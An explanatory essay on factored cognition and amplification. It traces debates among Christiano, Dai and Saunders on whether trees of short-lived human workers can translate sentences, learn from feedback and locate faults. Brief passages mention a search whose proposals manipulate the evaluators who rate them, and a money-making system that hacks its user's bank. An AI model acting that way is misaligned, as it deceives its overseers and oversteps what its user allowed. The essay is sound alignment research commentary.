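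In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, readers argued about how little time each worker could have. One reader doubted that a tree could do a year's worth of brilliant scientific work unless its members became human transistors. A defender of the scheme asked whether 100,000 scientists who each had a week, one after another, couldn't match one scientist with a year. The doubter thought they probably could, because each might need only a day or two to take in earlier results, but didn't believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though they would have about 10,000 times as many minutes in total.

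How much a new worker has to absorb also depends on the problem. Another reader gave the example of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan within a set of limits. All the information required for the next step is in one table of numbers, so a worker can take the table, do one step and pass it on. The reader expected creative science to be different, and could imagine a scientist spending a week digesting earlier work and disappearing before adding anything.

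The defender answered that the knowledge could be divided as well as the work. For example, if a theory says that the world is the only thing that fits both condition A and condition B, one person could be responsible for A and another for B, and neither would have to absorb the whole theory. The defender added that calculus can't be a counterexample, because anything that people can write down formally is easy to distribute, and intuition only reaches the same results faster than the formal rules would.

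Without intuition, a discovery that is possible in principle can easily take too long to make in practice. Formal rules determine which steps are allowed, and a mathematician's intuition picks out the promising ones. Suppose that a derivation takes 20 steps, with ten allowed moves at each. Trying every combination would take 10²⁰ attempts, while someone whose intuition narrows each choice to two would need at most about a million. A budget of 10⁹ operations might be enough for a million attempts, but it would fall far short of what 10²⁰ would require.

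The defender suggested replacing a flash of insight with a search through many proposals. But a powerful search may find a proposal that fools the workers who evaluate it. Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry about a system that evolves whatever answers its workers rate most highly. Anything much cleverer than the workers might get high ratings by manipulating them.

### Knowledge that waits for its cue

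Some of what people know comes to mind when a situation calls for it, without their deciding to look for it. One objection to factored cognition compares this to a meeting in which someone sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea that the first person tried last week, and then explains why it failed. A short-lived worker delivers a report and leaves, so it isn't there to object when the bad idea comes up later.

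Suppose the student on day 12 discovers that the slope formula breaks down when h is exactly zero, because it becomes zero divided by zero. On day 300, another student sets h to zero too early. Someone who had made this mistake before might notice at once, but this student doesn't know there is a warning to look for.

A tree could get around this by assigning a separate worker to each earlier warning at every step, to check whether the warning applied. With 10,000 warnings, every step would need 10,000 extra checks. That is a lot of work, but it would let the tree use knowledge that no one had thought to ask for. Filing the warnings by topic would take far less work. With ten options at each level, a worker could reach any of the 10,000 in four choices. But the worker would have to recognise what kind of situation it was facing, and that ability is a large part of experience.

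### Parts with short solutions

Learning may be a matter of finding good ways to divide a subject. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they manage a complicated subject by treating most of it as finished parts whose insides they can ignore. A chess player who thinks about a position for an hour ends up with many loosely connected ideas that would be hard to put in a note. If the player asks only how good a particular bishop move is, finding the answer might take a long time, but the whole answer may be "terrible", and the player can use it in the rest of the analysis without the reasoning behind it.

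On this view, a student and a tree of workers both look for parts with short solutions. The slope rule for x² is one such part. It also makes the warning from day 12 unnecessary, because the finished rule, 2x, has no h that someone could set to zero too early. The better a subject is divided, the less often a worker needs to know what happened inside another part. The objection about the meeting therefore matters most while a subject is new and nobody has divided it well.

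A short solution is helpful but not essential. A worker could pass on a complete description of an hour's work, as in Ought's chain. This still divides the problem, though probably not efficiently, because one person has to write the description and another has to read it. It also works only if the worker can put everything they have learned into words. Long results are not a problem if workers can handle them piece by piece, as when comparing a pair of million-digit numbers.

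Someone still has to work out how to divide calculus into parts. Textbooks divide it neatly because they were written by people who already understood it. Like the one-day students, the inventors of calculus didn't understand it when they began, but they had years in which they could use each partial answer to find a better question.

A simple model shows what a chain would need in order to do the same. Suppose that each answered question increases a person's understanding by a fraction c, because people who understand more ask better questions. After n questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ⁿ. If each student has time for 20 questions and c is 0.1, the factor is about 6.7. Now suppose that the notes pass on only a fraction r of what the student understood. From one student to the next, understanding changes by a factor of

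r(1 + c)ⁿ

With r = 0.2, the notes lose 80% of a student's understanding every night, but the factor is still about 1.3, so the chain keeps advancing, though much more slowly than a single person would. With r = 0.1, the factor is about 0.67, so each student finishes the day understanding less than the one before, until the notes are useless and every student understands only what one person can learn in a day.

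## Translating a sentence that no worker sees whole

Written notes can only pass on what someone can put into words, and translators can't do that with most of what they know. Someone who speaks English and French reads a sentence and a translation comes to mind. If a colleague asks why they chose one tense over another, they may only be able to say that the other sounded wrong. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested translation to Christiano as an example of an ability that a tree of workers would lose by dividing the task.

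### Knowledge reachable only through whole sentences

Christiano considers a person who has learned to predict a function f from many pairs (x, f(x)), where x is an English phrase and f(x) is its French translation. The person may be able to use what they have learned only by reading an x and seeing what comes to mind, in which case they can't divide the work of computing f among helpers. Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, compares the translator to a neural network whose knowledge is in the weights of its deep layers and can be accessed only by supplying the kind of input the network learned from. For a translator, that input is a sentence and its context.

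Translating "couldn't" into French can require the rest of the sentence. French usually uses one past tense for something that people were generally unable to do (*ne pouvaient pas*) and another for something they failed to do on one occasion (*n'ont pas pu*). A translator who reads that some children "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time" will choose the first without thinking about it, because "at a time" implies that it kept happening. A translator with the same knowledge of French who sees only "couldn't sit still" can't tell which tense to use.

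In meta-execution, this loss is part of what is supposed to make the system safe. Christiano imagines a process that generates questions at random. Half the time, it does so by generating one question and then picking a subquestion that comes up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that the process produces the question Q, he defines the complexity of Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so that rarer questions count as more complex. He hopes that any text that could corrupt a worker is fairly complex, and that the tree can break every question into pieces simpler than that. A subquestion is simpler than the question it came from if many other questions could also have led to it. Suppose that each question has 16 subquestions. By Christiano's calculation, a subquestion is then simpler as long as the original makes up at most 1/32 of the total probability of all the questions that could have produced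 it. Someone who saw only the subquestion would have at most a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the original, which means that it leaves out at least five bits of information.

The subquestion "Is *sit still* an idiom?" passes this test easily, since it could come from thousands of sentences. But a translator choosing a tense needs to know which sentence it came from. Christiano was sure his definition wasn't the right one and expected to find a better one. Any replacement that relies on subquestions revealing little about the original will have the same drawback for translation.

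### The impoverished overseer

Christiano accepted the example and proposed to keep dividing tasks anyway. The tree would translate a sentence without any worker seeing the whole sentence, and the quality would fall. After enough rounds of amplification, the system might contain no knowledge of French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He wrote that this in effect replaces the original overseer with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

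The main question on this view is whether many copies of the impoverished overseer could together become as capable as anyone likes, or whether they would get stuck. Christiano conceded that they would never solve some problems, including some that one person can solve, because they would lack the knowledge. He thought this might be acceptable if the tree learned to use outside information well, including human expertise. It could then relearn French from dictionaries, translated documents and French speakers, and store the results in written state rather than in the workers' heads. That state could be as rich as anything an ordinary learning system might have acquired.

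Dai had two objections. By the time the tree began to relearn French, its workers would contribute little except the ability to carry out literal-minded tasks, so it was unclear why a tree should do the learning when engineers could train a neural network on the same material. Learning from French speakers would also bring back the original dilemma, because showing them long passages might corrupt them and leave the tree learning from corrupted experts, while showing them short ones wouldn't give it all the information it needed.

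The second objection is weaker against a library than against living experts. The tree's questions can't corrupt a dictionary printed years ago, and workers can consult it one entry at a time. A collection of translated documents is better still, because it records choices that the translators could never have explained. But the workers would have to work out the reasons for those choices themselves, from passages that none of them is allowed to read in full.

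The workers may also fail to notice that they need help. Dai pointed out that people with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence has more than one meaning. An impoverished overseer would settle on one meaning without realising it had a choice. Dai was more concerned about instructions than about French, since a system has to interpret a request before it can carry it out. A system told to make some money might hack into the user's bank without knowing that the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a capable system would probably avoid. He didn't expect the workers' basic responses to be good at detecting ambiguity. He hoped the tree would improve at it with more computation and data, and thought it would probably need to consult the outside world.

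### People as transistors

Saunders suggested preparing the workers better. Each worker has little time during a task, but AI researchers could spend as long as they liked beforehand training them and writing a manual that covered the ways small questions might mislead. Dai replied that workers who couldn't use their own feel for language would be "human transistors", carrying out mechanical steps that someone else had designed. If researchers can write such a manual, they might as well program a computer to follow it.

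Saunders gave an example in which a person might still be useful. A worker receives a sentence in the form "[s1] w [s2]", with one visible word, w, and everything before and after it hidden behind pointers. The worker lists the meanings of w and sends out a separate question for each, asking what the sentence means if w has that meaning. In a world without dictionaries, preparing a person to do this would take much less effort than compiling a dictionary. Dai answered that dictionaries do exist and aren't very expensive to produce. Christiano replied that people could do the same for grammatical phrases of up to ten words, which no dictionary could list in full.

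Saunders acknowledged the limits of his example. The worker understands the word but doesn't know its context. They can think of sentences in which the word would be ambiguous, but they can't find out whether the hidden sentence is one of them, so they give the same answer whatever the sentence is.

Dai then set a harder test. The tree has to translate at least as well as the best machine translator, and its workers are expert translators who are better than the machine. The only way Dai knew to guarantee that quality was for the workers to emulate the machine's neural network, each acting as a transistor or a neuron. Universality means that this would work, but the workers would have to ignore everything they knew about translation, even what the words mean.

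In *The Game*, a Soviet science fiction story (Dneprov, 1961), 1,400 young mathematicians sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for about four hours, following rules that mean nothing to them. The next day, their professor reveals that they were acting as the parts of a computer, the Ural, and had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese. In English, the result reads "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt". The last word should have been "effort", but one participant had grown tired and left early.

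The professor had given the grammar rules to the Ukrainian team and the dictionary to the Russian team before the game began, so the participants collectively used a skill without acquiring one. They used it very inefficiently, spending about 5,600 hours on a ten-word sentence, more than seven times the 750 class hours that the FSI allows for French. The garbled word also points to a weakness in using people this way. Anyone who read "continuous ekkedt" would have known something had gone wrong, but the participants saw only digits.

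Christiano gave two reasons for using a tree even if its workers had to follow a fixed procedure. The first, which he considered more important, was that researchers might have an algorithm that works but is exponentially slow, and amplification with distillation could turn it into something fast enough to compete with ordinary machine learning. The second was that people who see only small inputs can express far more than hand-written rules can. Dai pointed out that the first reason makes the people unnecessary, because the algorithm could serve as the worker. Christiano agreed, and thought that if his approach worked at all, there was about a 50% chance it would work this way.

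### Translating by way of meaning

Christiano thought the workers could use a different method that produced better results, instead of copying the neural translator. A fast model could then learn to reproduce those results. In his method, the workers first turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, then turn that representation into text in the other language. As the tree grows, the representation becomes richer and includes details such as connotation.

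To find out what a phrase means, a worker might ask whether it is an idiom, or whether a rule of grammar could have produced it and, if so, how its meaning depends on its parts. Each question leads to others, such as which sentences in a database contain similar constructions, whether a proposed meaning fits how people use the phrase there, and what the most surprising consequence would be if that meaning were correct.

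The meanings are messages containing pointers. Christiano's example is the phrase "something you design for the present". One possible meaning is a thing that the listener regularly designs for use at the time of designing it. He represents this as a short message with pointers to the speaker, the listener, the thing and the purpose, so a worker can handle it without opening every part. In another possible meaning, "present" would be a gift.

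Dai asked to see one complete path through such a tree, with the exact input and output at each step, and chose an English sentence with a subtle ambiguity: "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still for more than ..." By Saunders's conversion, the sentence's length of 20 words allows about 10¹⁶ possible inputs, which is between the numbers that Christiano thought probably safe and probably unsafe.

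Christiano replied with a sketch. The worker at the top gets a pointer to the list of words and goes through each of the 19 ways to cut it in two. For each cut, the worker asks other workers for the most plausible meanings of the left and right parts, and how plausible each meaning is. The worker then pairs every meaning on the left with every meaning on the right, and asks what each pair could mean together and how plausible the combination is.

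One of the cuts comes between "class" and "couldn't". The left part is a noun phrase whose use implies {x} and which refers to {y}. The right part is a verb phrase which implies {z} and says that its subject satisfies {w}. The combined meaning is that x and z are true and that y satisfies w. Christiano didn't write out the contents of the pointers, but they could be something like this:

| Pointer | Possible contents |
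|---|---|
| {x} | He has a class, and it includes undisciplined children |
| {y} | Some of those children |
| {z} | There were repeated occasions for sitting still |
| {w} | Unable to sit still for longer than a few seconds |

The worker who combines the two parts needn't know anything about children or classes. Another cut comes after "for", which separates "more than a few seconds at a time" from a left part that ends mid-phrase. The workers should give this cut a low score, but they have to examine it first.

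Workers judge how plausible a combined meaning is by considering what would follow from it and whether that is likely, what other words the writer could have used to say the same thing, and how often anyone would want to say it. In a deeper tree, they would also search large databases to see how common each construction is. Unlike the mathematicians in the stadium, these workers use their own judgement at every step.

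Christiano based his optimism on a game in which one player names a task that seems hard to divide, the other divides it, and they continue with whichever piece looks hardest. He found it "very hard to get stuck". This is some evidence that every question has sensible subquestions, but much weaker evidence that the answers would combine into a good translation, because nobody in the game has to carry out the work.

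### Counting the questions

Let T(n) be the number of questions about phrases that the tree asks for a phrase of n words, including the question about the phrase itself. A single word needs one question, so T(1) = 1. A longer phrase can be cut in n − 1 places, and each cut produces a left part and a right part. Across all the cuts, every length from 1 to n − 1 comes up twice:

T(n) = 1 + 2[T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n − 1)]

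This gives T(2) = 3 and T(3) = 9. Each extra word multiplies the total by three, so T(n) = 3ⁿ⁻¹. For Dai's sentence the total is 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion. That exceeds Christiano's example budget of 10⁹ operations, even without counting the work of judging which meanings fit together.

Nearly all of these questions are repeats. "Sit still" comes up inside "couldn't sit still", inside "sit still for", and inside every longer phrase that contains it. With caching, the workers need to answer the question about each phrase only once:

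| Words in the sentence | Questions without caching | Different phrases | Ways to cut them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 81 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 19,683 | 55 | 165 |
| 20 | 1,162,261,467 | 210 | 1,330 |

The 210 phrases are the 20 single words (counting both occurrences of "a"), the 19 pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to the whole sentence. A sentence of n words has n(n + 1)/2 phrases, and there are (n + 1)n(n − 1)/6 ways to cut them in two. Computer programs have used the same shortcut to analyse the grammar of sentences since the 1960s.

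Most of the remaining work is combining meanings. If the workers keep ten possible meanings for each phrase, each cut produces 100 pairs, and the 1,330 cuts produce 133,000. At a minute per pair, that is about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, even if nobody consults a database or asks a further question.

Christiano put no limit on the computation in the whole tree. He expected it to be exorbitant, but a trained model would replace the tree in practice. He did require that learning all the subtasks should not be much harder than learning the task itself. Dai argued that translation might fail this requirement. Machine learning could already learn to translate in 2018, but as far as Dai knew, it couldn't learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. Translating by way of linguistics would then require a skill that was harder to learn than translation. Christiano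 agreed that this restriction applies to his approach in general.

Dai gave a similar example from physics. A neural network might learn to predict a property of a molecule directly from data, while a tree that divided the problem sensibly would end up simulating quantum mechanics, which seems much harder to learn. Christiano answered that the tree doesn't have to use quantum mechanics and should find whatever regularity the network relies on. For translation, the gap has narrowed since 2018, because language models can now explain idioms and analyse sentences in addition to translating them, although they learned all of this by ordinary training.

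### What caching assumes

The workers save one answer for "couldn't sit still" and reuse it for every cut that produces the phrase. That works only if the phrase's possible meanings, and their order of plausibility, don't depend on the rest of the sentence. Linguists call rules of grammar with this property context-free. But a translator relies on context, which the workers lost when they split the sentence. The reduction from 1.2 billion questions to 210 therefore depends on ignoring the information that Dai was worried about.

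The workers could try to preserve it by saving every possible meaning. For "couldn't sit still" they would record both a habit and a single occasion, and the worker who later adds "at a time" would choose the habit. This works for one ambiguity, but the combinations multiply. If each of the 20 words had two meanings and nobody ruled any out, the sentence would have 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. So the workers have to discard unlikely meanings before they know what the other words are. If they keep the ten best meanings of a phrase, the eleventh is lost, even if the rest of the sentence would have made it the obvious choice.

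Workers could also include some context in each question, such as a pointer to one possible meaning of the surrounding words. A saved answer would then apply only in that context. A two-word phrase has 18 other words around it, and if each has two meanings, that phrase alone could have 2¹⁸, or 262,144, different contexts. A short summary of the context would greatly reduce that number. For example, "This sentence describes a habit" is enough to settle the French tense. But someone has to know that habit matters here and that, say, the children's ages don't.

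### The reading that the parts don't supply

Christiano took the second meaning of Dai's sentence to be that the undisciplined children in general tended to be unable to sit still. Combining the sentence's parts doesn't produce this meaning, because "some of" picks out only part of the group. The tree would have to go much deeper to find it, and Christiano wasn't sure it could without one of two kinds of search.

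In one approach, workers search a very large database and find that people sometimes use this kind of wording loosely. The database has to be large because the loose use is probably uncommon, and because a sentence counts as evidence only if the text around it makes clear what the writer meant. In the other approach, workers start from the literal meaning and list similar meanings that a writer might have confused with it. These alternatives don't match the words as well, but one can still be more probable than the literal meaning if it is a much more likely thing to say.

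The plausibility of a meaning is proportional to how often people want to express it, multiplied by how often they choose these words when they do. Suppose people want to make the general claim about the children five times as often as the literal one, but use this wording for it only one time in 100, compared with one time in ten for the literal claim. The scores are 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 for the general meaning and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for the literal one, so the literal meaning is twice as likely. Now suppose the paragraph before the sentence described a class in which hardly anybody behaved, which makes the general claim 50 times as common as the literal one. Its score rises to 0.5, and it becomes five times as likely as the literal meaning. A worker who hadn't seen that paragraph would choose the wrong meaning.

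Christiano added that he might have missed another grammatical reading, since he hadn't worked through the whole tree. He wasn't certain that he had found the ambiguity, even though he had read the complete sentence and Dai had told him it was ambiguous. Workers who see only a few words of the sentence would not be told that it is ambiguous.

### A concept that no worker has

Christiano's method depends on what the workers know about language. Dai asked what would happen if they lacked an important concept, such as implicature. An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating. "Some of the children couldn't sit still" suggests that the others could, but a speaker can add "in fact, none of them could" without contradiction. The philosopher Paul Grice named implicature in the 1960s, but people had always understood such suggestions, and most still do without knowing the word.

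In Dai's own sentence, workers who had never heard of implicature might mistakenly record the meaning of "some" as "some but not all", then reject the general reading because it would contradict the words. Workers who knew the concept would treat "not all" as a suggestion that the context can cancel, and would keep the general reading possible. A translator who reads the whole sentence doesn't need the concept, but the tree does, because its workers have to write down what the translator does by feel.

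Saunders suggested that a tree could recover from errors by running several versions of a question with different approaches or random choices. Dai replied that this wouldn't help if the whole field of linguistics was mistaken about something, since every worker would make the same mistake. Saunders agreed that random variation corrects only the errors that some workers avoid, and that a tree could hardly be expected to reinvent linguistics in the middle of a translation. He thought the tree might still recover later if somebody reported that the finished translation was wrong.

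Christiano instead imagined that when a translation went wrong, the system would add the example to its database and rely on whatever mechanism makes decisions from the database. Dai asked what this mechanism could be. If it can supply a concept that linguists haven't discovered, it seems capable of scientific research in general. No particular task could then show that the approach fails, because its defenders could always say that the tree would invent the tools it needed.

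Christiano rejected this interpretation. He wanted the tree to handle such cases by the same mechanism an ordinary learning system uses, which isn't scientific research. That mechanism might be a rule that works well but has no detectable internal structure, in which case the tree would need a safe version of it. When Dai asked how the tree would find such a rule, Christiano said that some trial and error was unavoidable, although he had warned earlier that searching for trees that perform well brings back the normal problems of machine learning. A tree that learned French this way could end up with rules that its workers can apply but can't explain, and the workers' supervisors would understand those rules no better than they understand a translator's intuition.

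## Correcting the tree after a mistake

Suppose a customer reports that a translated sentence is wrong. A neural network can learn from the complaint by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and should then do a little better on similar sentences. A tree of workers has no weights to adjust, and what its workers know doesn't change from one day to the next. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai asked what the equivalent of gradient descent would be for meta-execution.

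Workers can run any program, so they can run one that learns. If the learner is small enough, a person can follow every call.

### One update in nineteen calls

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s, is one of the simplest programs that learn. It sorts examples into positive and negative. Each example is a list of numbers, x, and the learner keeps a list of weights, w, with one weight for each number. It multiplies them in pairs and adds up the results:

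score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The learner answers "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. It changes the weights only after a wrong answer, adding x to w if the right answer was positive and subtracting x if it was negative.

The learner's job might be to choose a French past tense for "couldn't", with "positive" meaning the tense used for habits (*ne pouvaient pas*). The first number is 1 if the sentence has a phrase that suggests repetition, such as "at a time", and the second is 1 if it mentions a single occasion. The third is always 1, which lets the learner favour one tense when there are no clues. Dai's sentence about the undisciplined children becomes (1, 0, 1), labelled positive. With starting weights of (0, 0, 0), the score is 0. A positive answer requires a score above zero, so the learner wrongly answers negative, and the new weights should be (1, 0, 1).

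In meta-execution, each list is a message with one pointer to the first number and another to the rest of the list. The worker at the top asks for the score, then for the kind of correction needed, then for the new weights. Here is every question in the update:

| Question | What the worker sees | Reply | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the weights be after this example? | Closed pointers to the weights, the inputs and the label | Pointer to the new weights | 1 |
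| What is the score for these weights and inputs? | Closed pointers to the first weight, the first input and the rest of each list | 0 | 3 |
| What is the score for these? | Two empty lists | 0 | 1 |
| What is this weight times this input? | 0 and 1; 0 and 0; 0 and 1 | 0 each time | 3 |
| What is this product plus the score for the rest? | 0 and 0 | 0 | 3 |
| How should the weights change, given this score and label? | 0 and "positive" | Add the inputs | 1 |
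| What are these weights with these inputs added? | Closed pointers to the first weight, the first input and the rest of each list | Pointer to a new list | 3 |
| What are these with these added? | Two empty lists | An empty list | 1 |
| What is this weight plus this input? | 0 and 1; 0 and 0; 0 and 1 | 1; 0; 1 | 3 |

The workers build the new list of weights starting from its end. The worker with two empty lists replies with an empty list. The worker above it, which has the third weight, gets the sum 0 + 1 = 1 from a helper and replies with a new message, "first element 1, nothing remaining". The next worker adds a 0 in front of that, and the one after that adds a 1 in front. The top worker returns a pointer to the result as the agent's new state. The old list of three zeros still exists, but the next example will arrive with a pointer to the new one.

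For d weights, finding the score takes 3d + 1 calls and adding the inputs takes 2d + 1. With the top worker and the worker who chooses the correction, the total is

5d + 4

or 19 calls for three weights and 5,004 for a thousand. An example that the learner gets right needs only 3d + 3, because nobody has to compute new weights. These counts assume numbers short enough for one worker to multiply or add, which won't hold for a real neural network, and such a network also has vastly more weights.

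A second example could be "The undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still for yesterday's photograph", which becomes (0, 1, 1) with a negative label. The current weights give it a score of 1, so the learner wrongly chooses the tense for habits. Subtracting the inputs changes the weights to (1, −1, 0). The first sentence now scores 1 and the second −1, so both answers are correct. After 38 calls, the system has learned a small piece of French grammar from two corrected sentences, and the workers that did the arithmetic were never given any words from either sentence.

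Credit assignment takes no judgement here. The second weight didn't affect the first score, because its input was 0, so the rule leaves it unchanged. If any set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, the perceptron will find one after a limited number of mistakes. But somebody who knew French had to choose repetition and single occasions as the things to look for. The tree in Christiano's translation example has to get such ideas from its workers' answers in ordinary language, and there is no standard rule for correcting those answers.

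### Revising the background knowledge

Saunders first suggested that every task should come with written background knowledge, such as a description of what the user wants or information about the language. After a complaint, the tree would get the task of updating this background for later workers, using the original input, its output and the feedback.

He later gave an example in which a tree controls an agent in a room with a vase, but has no information that the vase can break. One worker searches the database for anything about the vase, finds nothing, and carries on. The vase breaks and the tree receives negative feedback. The tree then works out that it would have made a better decision if the database had contained the fact that vases are breakable, and adds that fact. The next time, everything happens as before until the same worker's search, which now returns the new fact, so the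 agent treats the vase with more care.

The vase is a favourable case because a worker had already searched for information about it, so the empty result shows where the missing fact belongs. If no worker had thought to search, no worker would read the new database entry. The tree also has to pick the right lesson, since a broken vase could equally mean that the agent's grip is weak or that the table wobbles. Saunders said he and Dai were trying to settle whether the tree could do this step in a reasonable time, when each worker understands only a little of the original decision.

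Dai had also thought of updating the background knowledge, but didn't see how the tree would use it. A customer complains about a whole translated sentence, which may depend on thousands of small judgements. A neural network's training method calculates which weights to change. In the tree, the workers are fixed and nothing indicates which of their judgements led to the bad translation.

### Passing corrections down the tree

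Saunders thought designers could build the tree so that errors were traceable, much as some programs are easier to debug than others. If one word in a translation is wrong, the system finds the worker who produced that word, checks which of the worker's inputs was wrong, and traces where that input came from.

Dai answered with the example of translating a sentence that has two possible meanings into a language that can't preserve the ambiguity. The tree has to choose, so one large subtree estimates how likely meaning A is and another does the same for meaning B. If the tree chooses A and the customer meant B, we know only that the estimate for A was too high or the estimate for B was too low. Either error could result from many judgements further down, rather than from a wrong word that can be traced.

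Saunders then proposed starting at the top, where the feedback supplies the right answer. For each subquestion, a worker asks what answer would have made the result more correct. Those answers become the targets for the helpers who answered the subquestions, and the process repeats at the next level down.

This closely resembles backpropagation, the method neural networks use for credit assignment. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes backpropagation as going backward through a computation to find how the error changes with each adjustable number. Suppose a computation multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 6, when the result should have been 12. A small increase in the 2 raises the product by three times that increase, while a small increase in the 3 raises it by twice that increase. Backpropagation therefore raises both numbers slightly, the 2 by more than the 3. With squared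 error as the measure and a small step size, they might become 2.18 and 3.12, which gives a product of about 6.8. Repeating this process brings the product to 12.

A worker who understands multiplication could instead leave the 3 alone, if it came from a reliable source, and change the 2 to 4 in a single step. Saunders saw this as a possible advantage over gradient descent, which only uses the slope at the current point. He wondered whether people with good intuition could also speed up the training of ordinary networks this way.

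Dai suspected that correcting every node, rather than following a single path, would take exponential time. Saunders replied that the system needs to visit each node only once, after the corrections from above have arrived, and that each visit takes a fixed amount of work. One round of correction should therefore take about as much work as the original run, though a correction might need several rounds, as backpropagation does. For the 20-word sentence with ten saved meanings per phrase, combining meanings took 133,000 judgements, so one round would take roughly as many again. That is a lot of work for one complaint, but it doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

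Caching complicates this estimate. The tree saves a single answer for "sit still", which is one of the two parts of 18 longer phrases in Dai's sentence. When a number is used in 18 places, backpropagation adds up the 18 nudges, but written suggestions can't be added up and some may contradict others, so a worker has to reconcile them.

Language models have since made it possible to try something very close to Saunders's proposal. TextGrad, a method for improving systems made of several language model calls, passes written criticism of the final result backward through those calls. For each call, a model reads the inputs, the output and the criticism, then suggests revisions to whatever came before, including instructions and code. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works well in fairly short chains but gets worse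 as they grow longer.

Chen and colleagues describe two ways in which it fails. If each model preserves all the criticism it receives and adds its own, the message grows exponentially. If the models summarise instead, the message stays short but loses the details that made it useful. Instructions to change one symbol in a loop may turn into advice to make the algorithm more efficient. They describe the loss as a bound on how specific the feedback can still be after k steps,

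S ≤ Cαᵏ

where S is between 0 and 1, C is a constant and α is less than 1. If α were 0.8 and C were 1, at most about 11% of the original specificity would survive ten steps, and about 1% would survive twenty. Chen and colleagues say that chains of 10 to 20 steps can already cause trouble in practice.

*TextResNet* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its experiments lengthened a chain by inserting steps that only had to rewrite their input without losing anything. TextGrad's performance fell quickly as the chain grew, and adding summaries made it worse. The paper's own method, which carries the earlier context along and treats each change as an addition to it, kept a high score with 20 steps. So the decline isn't inevitable, and pointers could similarly keep the full criticism available in a tree. But a worker reading a ten-word message would still have to know which pointer to open.

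### Finding the faulty step

Saunders's procedure looks for the fault among the answers a worker received from its helpers. Dai asked what would happen if all those answers were right and the worker had combined them badly. In that case, the worker can't learn to do better, and correcting the helpers would damage correct answers.

Saunders proposed moving the methods into the written state as well. In the extreme version, workers look up instructions for every operation, so the tree can correct a bad method as it would any other input and revise almost everything it does. But this removes most of what the workers contributed, and an error in one widely used instruction causes errors throughout the tree.

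Even deciding whether a worker or a helper was at fault can be difficult for people. In a later debate about HCH, a critic argued that credit assignment is one of the main limits on human organisations. Dai thought much of the trouble in organisations comes from people claiming credit for themselves, which workers in HCH would have no reason to do. The critic said that startups they had worked at, with about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, still had plenty of coordination problems. The critic also expected workers to blame wrong answers on subquestions elsewhere in the tree out of habit. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that workers need more than good intentions to diagnose mistakes accurately.

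Dai's other objection was that many steps in a tree are symbolic, and a mistake in one can be repaired in several ways. Suppose a worker has to say whether two clauses describe the same kind of event. The helpers report that each describes a single occasion, so the worker answers "yes", but the feedback shows that the answer should have been "no". One of the helpers must have been wrong, but nothing shows which. Saunders pointed out that backpropagation would adjust all the inputs and fix any problems in the next round. Here that would change both reports from "single occasion" to "habit", and the answer would still be "yes". In the multiplication example both numbers could change slightly, but a report can't be partway between "single occasion" and "habit".

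Trying every combination of repairs soon becomes impractical, since 20 steps of this kind give 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. Saunders agreed that such a search would take exponential time. He hoped that workers who understood the steps could rule out most of the combinations, which might reduce the work to roughly that of the original run, but neither he nor Dai had a way to show that it would.

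The same ambiguity arises when teams of AI agents fail. Researchers who study these failures look for the decisive step, the one where a correction would have changed the outcome, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a single failed run may contain several such steps.

A programmer debugging handwritten translation software can check whether the output of a large part of the program makes sense. If it doesn't, they check the parts that produced it, and repeat this until they find the fault. If each part calls ten others, four rounds are enough to search 10,000 parts. But the programmer relies on their own feel for the language to recognise a senseless result, and Dai pointed out that the tree lost this when it divided the sentence. Workers could judge each result with another tree of questions, but that tree would be larger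 than the one they were debugging and might share its mistakes. Distillation makes debugging harder still, because the trained model answers without producing a tree to inspect.

Language models have a feel for language, but they still find it hard to locate the mistake that made a run fail. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave twelve models the records of failed runs by AI agents and asked for the earliest step whose error caused the failure. On runs averaging nine steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found the right step 52% of the time. On runs averaging 29 steps, the best was Claude Opus 4.8, with 39%. Guessing would succeed roughly once in nine tries on the shorter runs and once in 29 on the longer ones, so the models did better than chance, but a correction procedure that relied on them would often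 revise the wrong step. The scores on the longer runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a very small test, so the ranking of the leading models means little.

Identifying the responsible agent was easier than identifying the step. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the longer runs but the right step in only 36%. In a tree where every worker answers one question and then stops, each agent takes only one step, so finding the agent is as hard as finding the step.

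Zheng and colleagues also used linear probes on seven small models. These probes are simple formulas trained to read information from a network's internal activity. For a Qwen model with seven billion weights, the best of three ways of asking the model found the faulty step in 14% of the shorter runs, while the probe found it in 48%. The probes were trained on runs where the faulty step was known, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the models seem to contain more information about the fault than appears in their answers. A tree whose workers communicate only in writing can't use that information unless somebody finds a way to get it into words.

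### Deciding from stored experience

After these exchanges, Dai wondered whether Christiano had a completely different idea, in which nobody was supposed to repair the tree. On this reading, with enough amplification, the tree might work out a better way of reasoning from first principles, reinvent linguistics, and translate using the new version instead of the one its workers started with.

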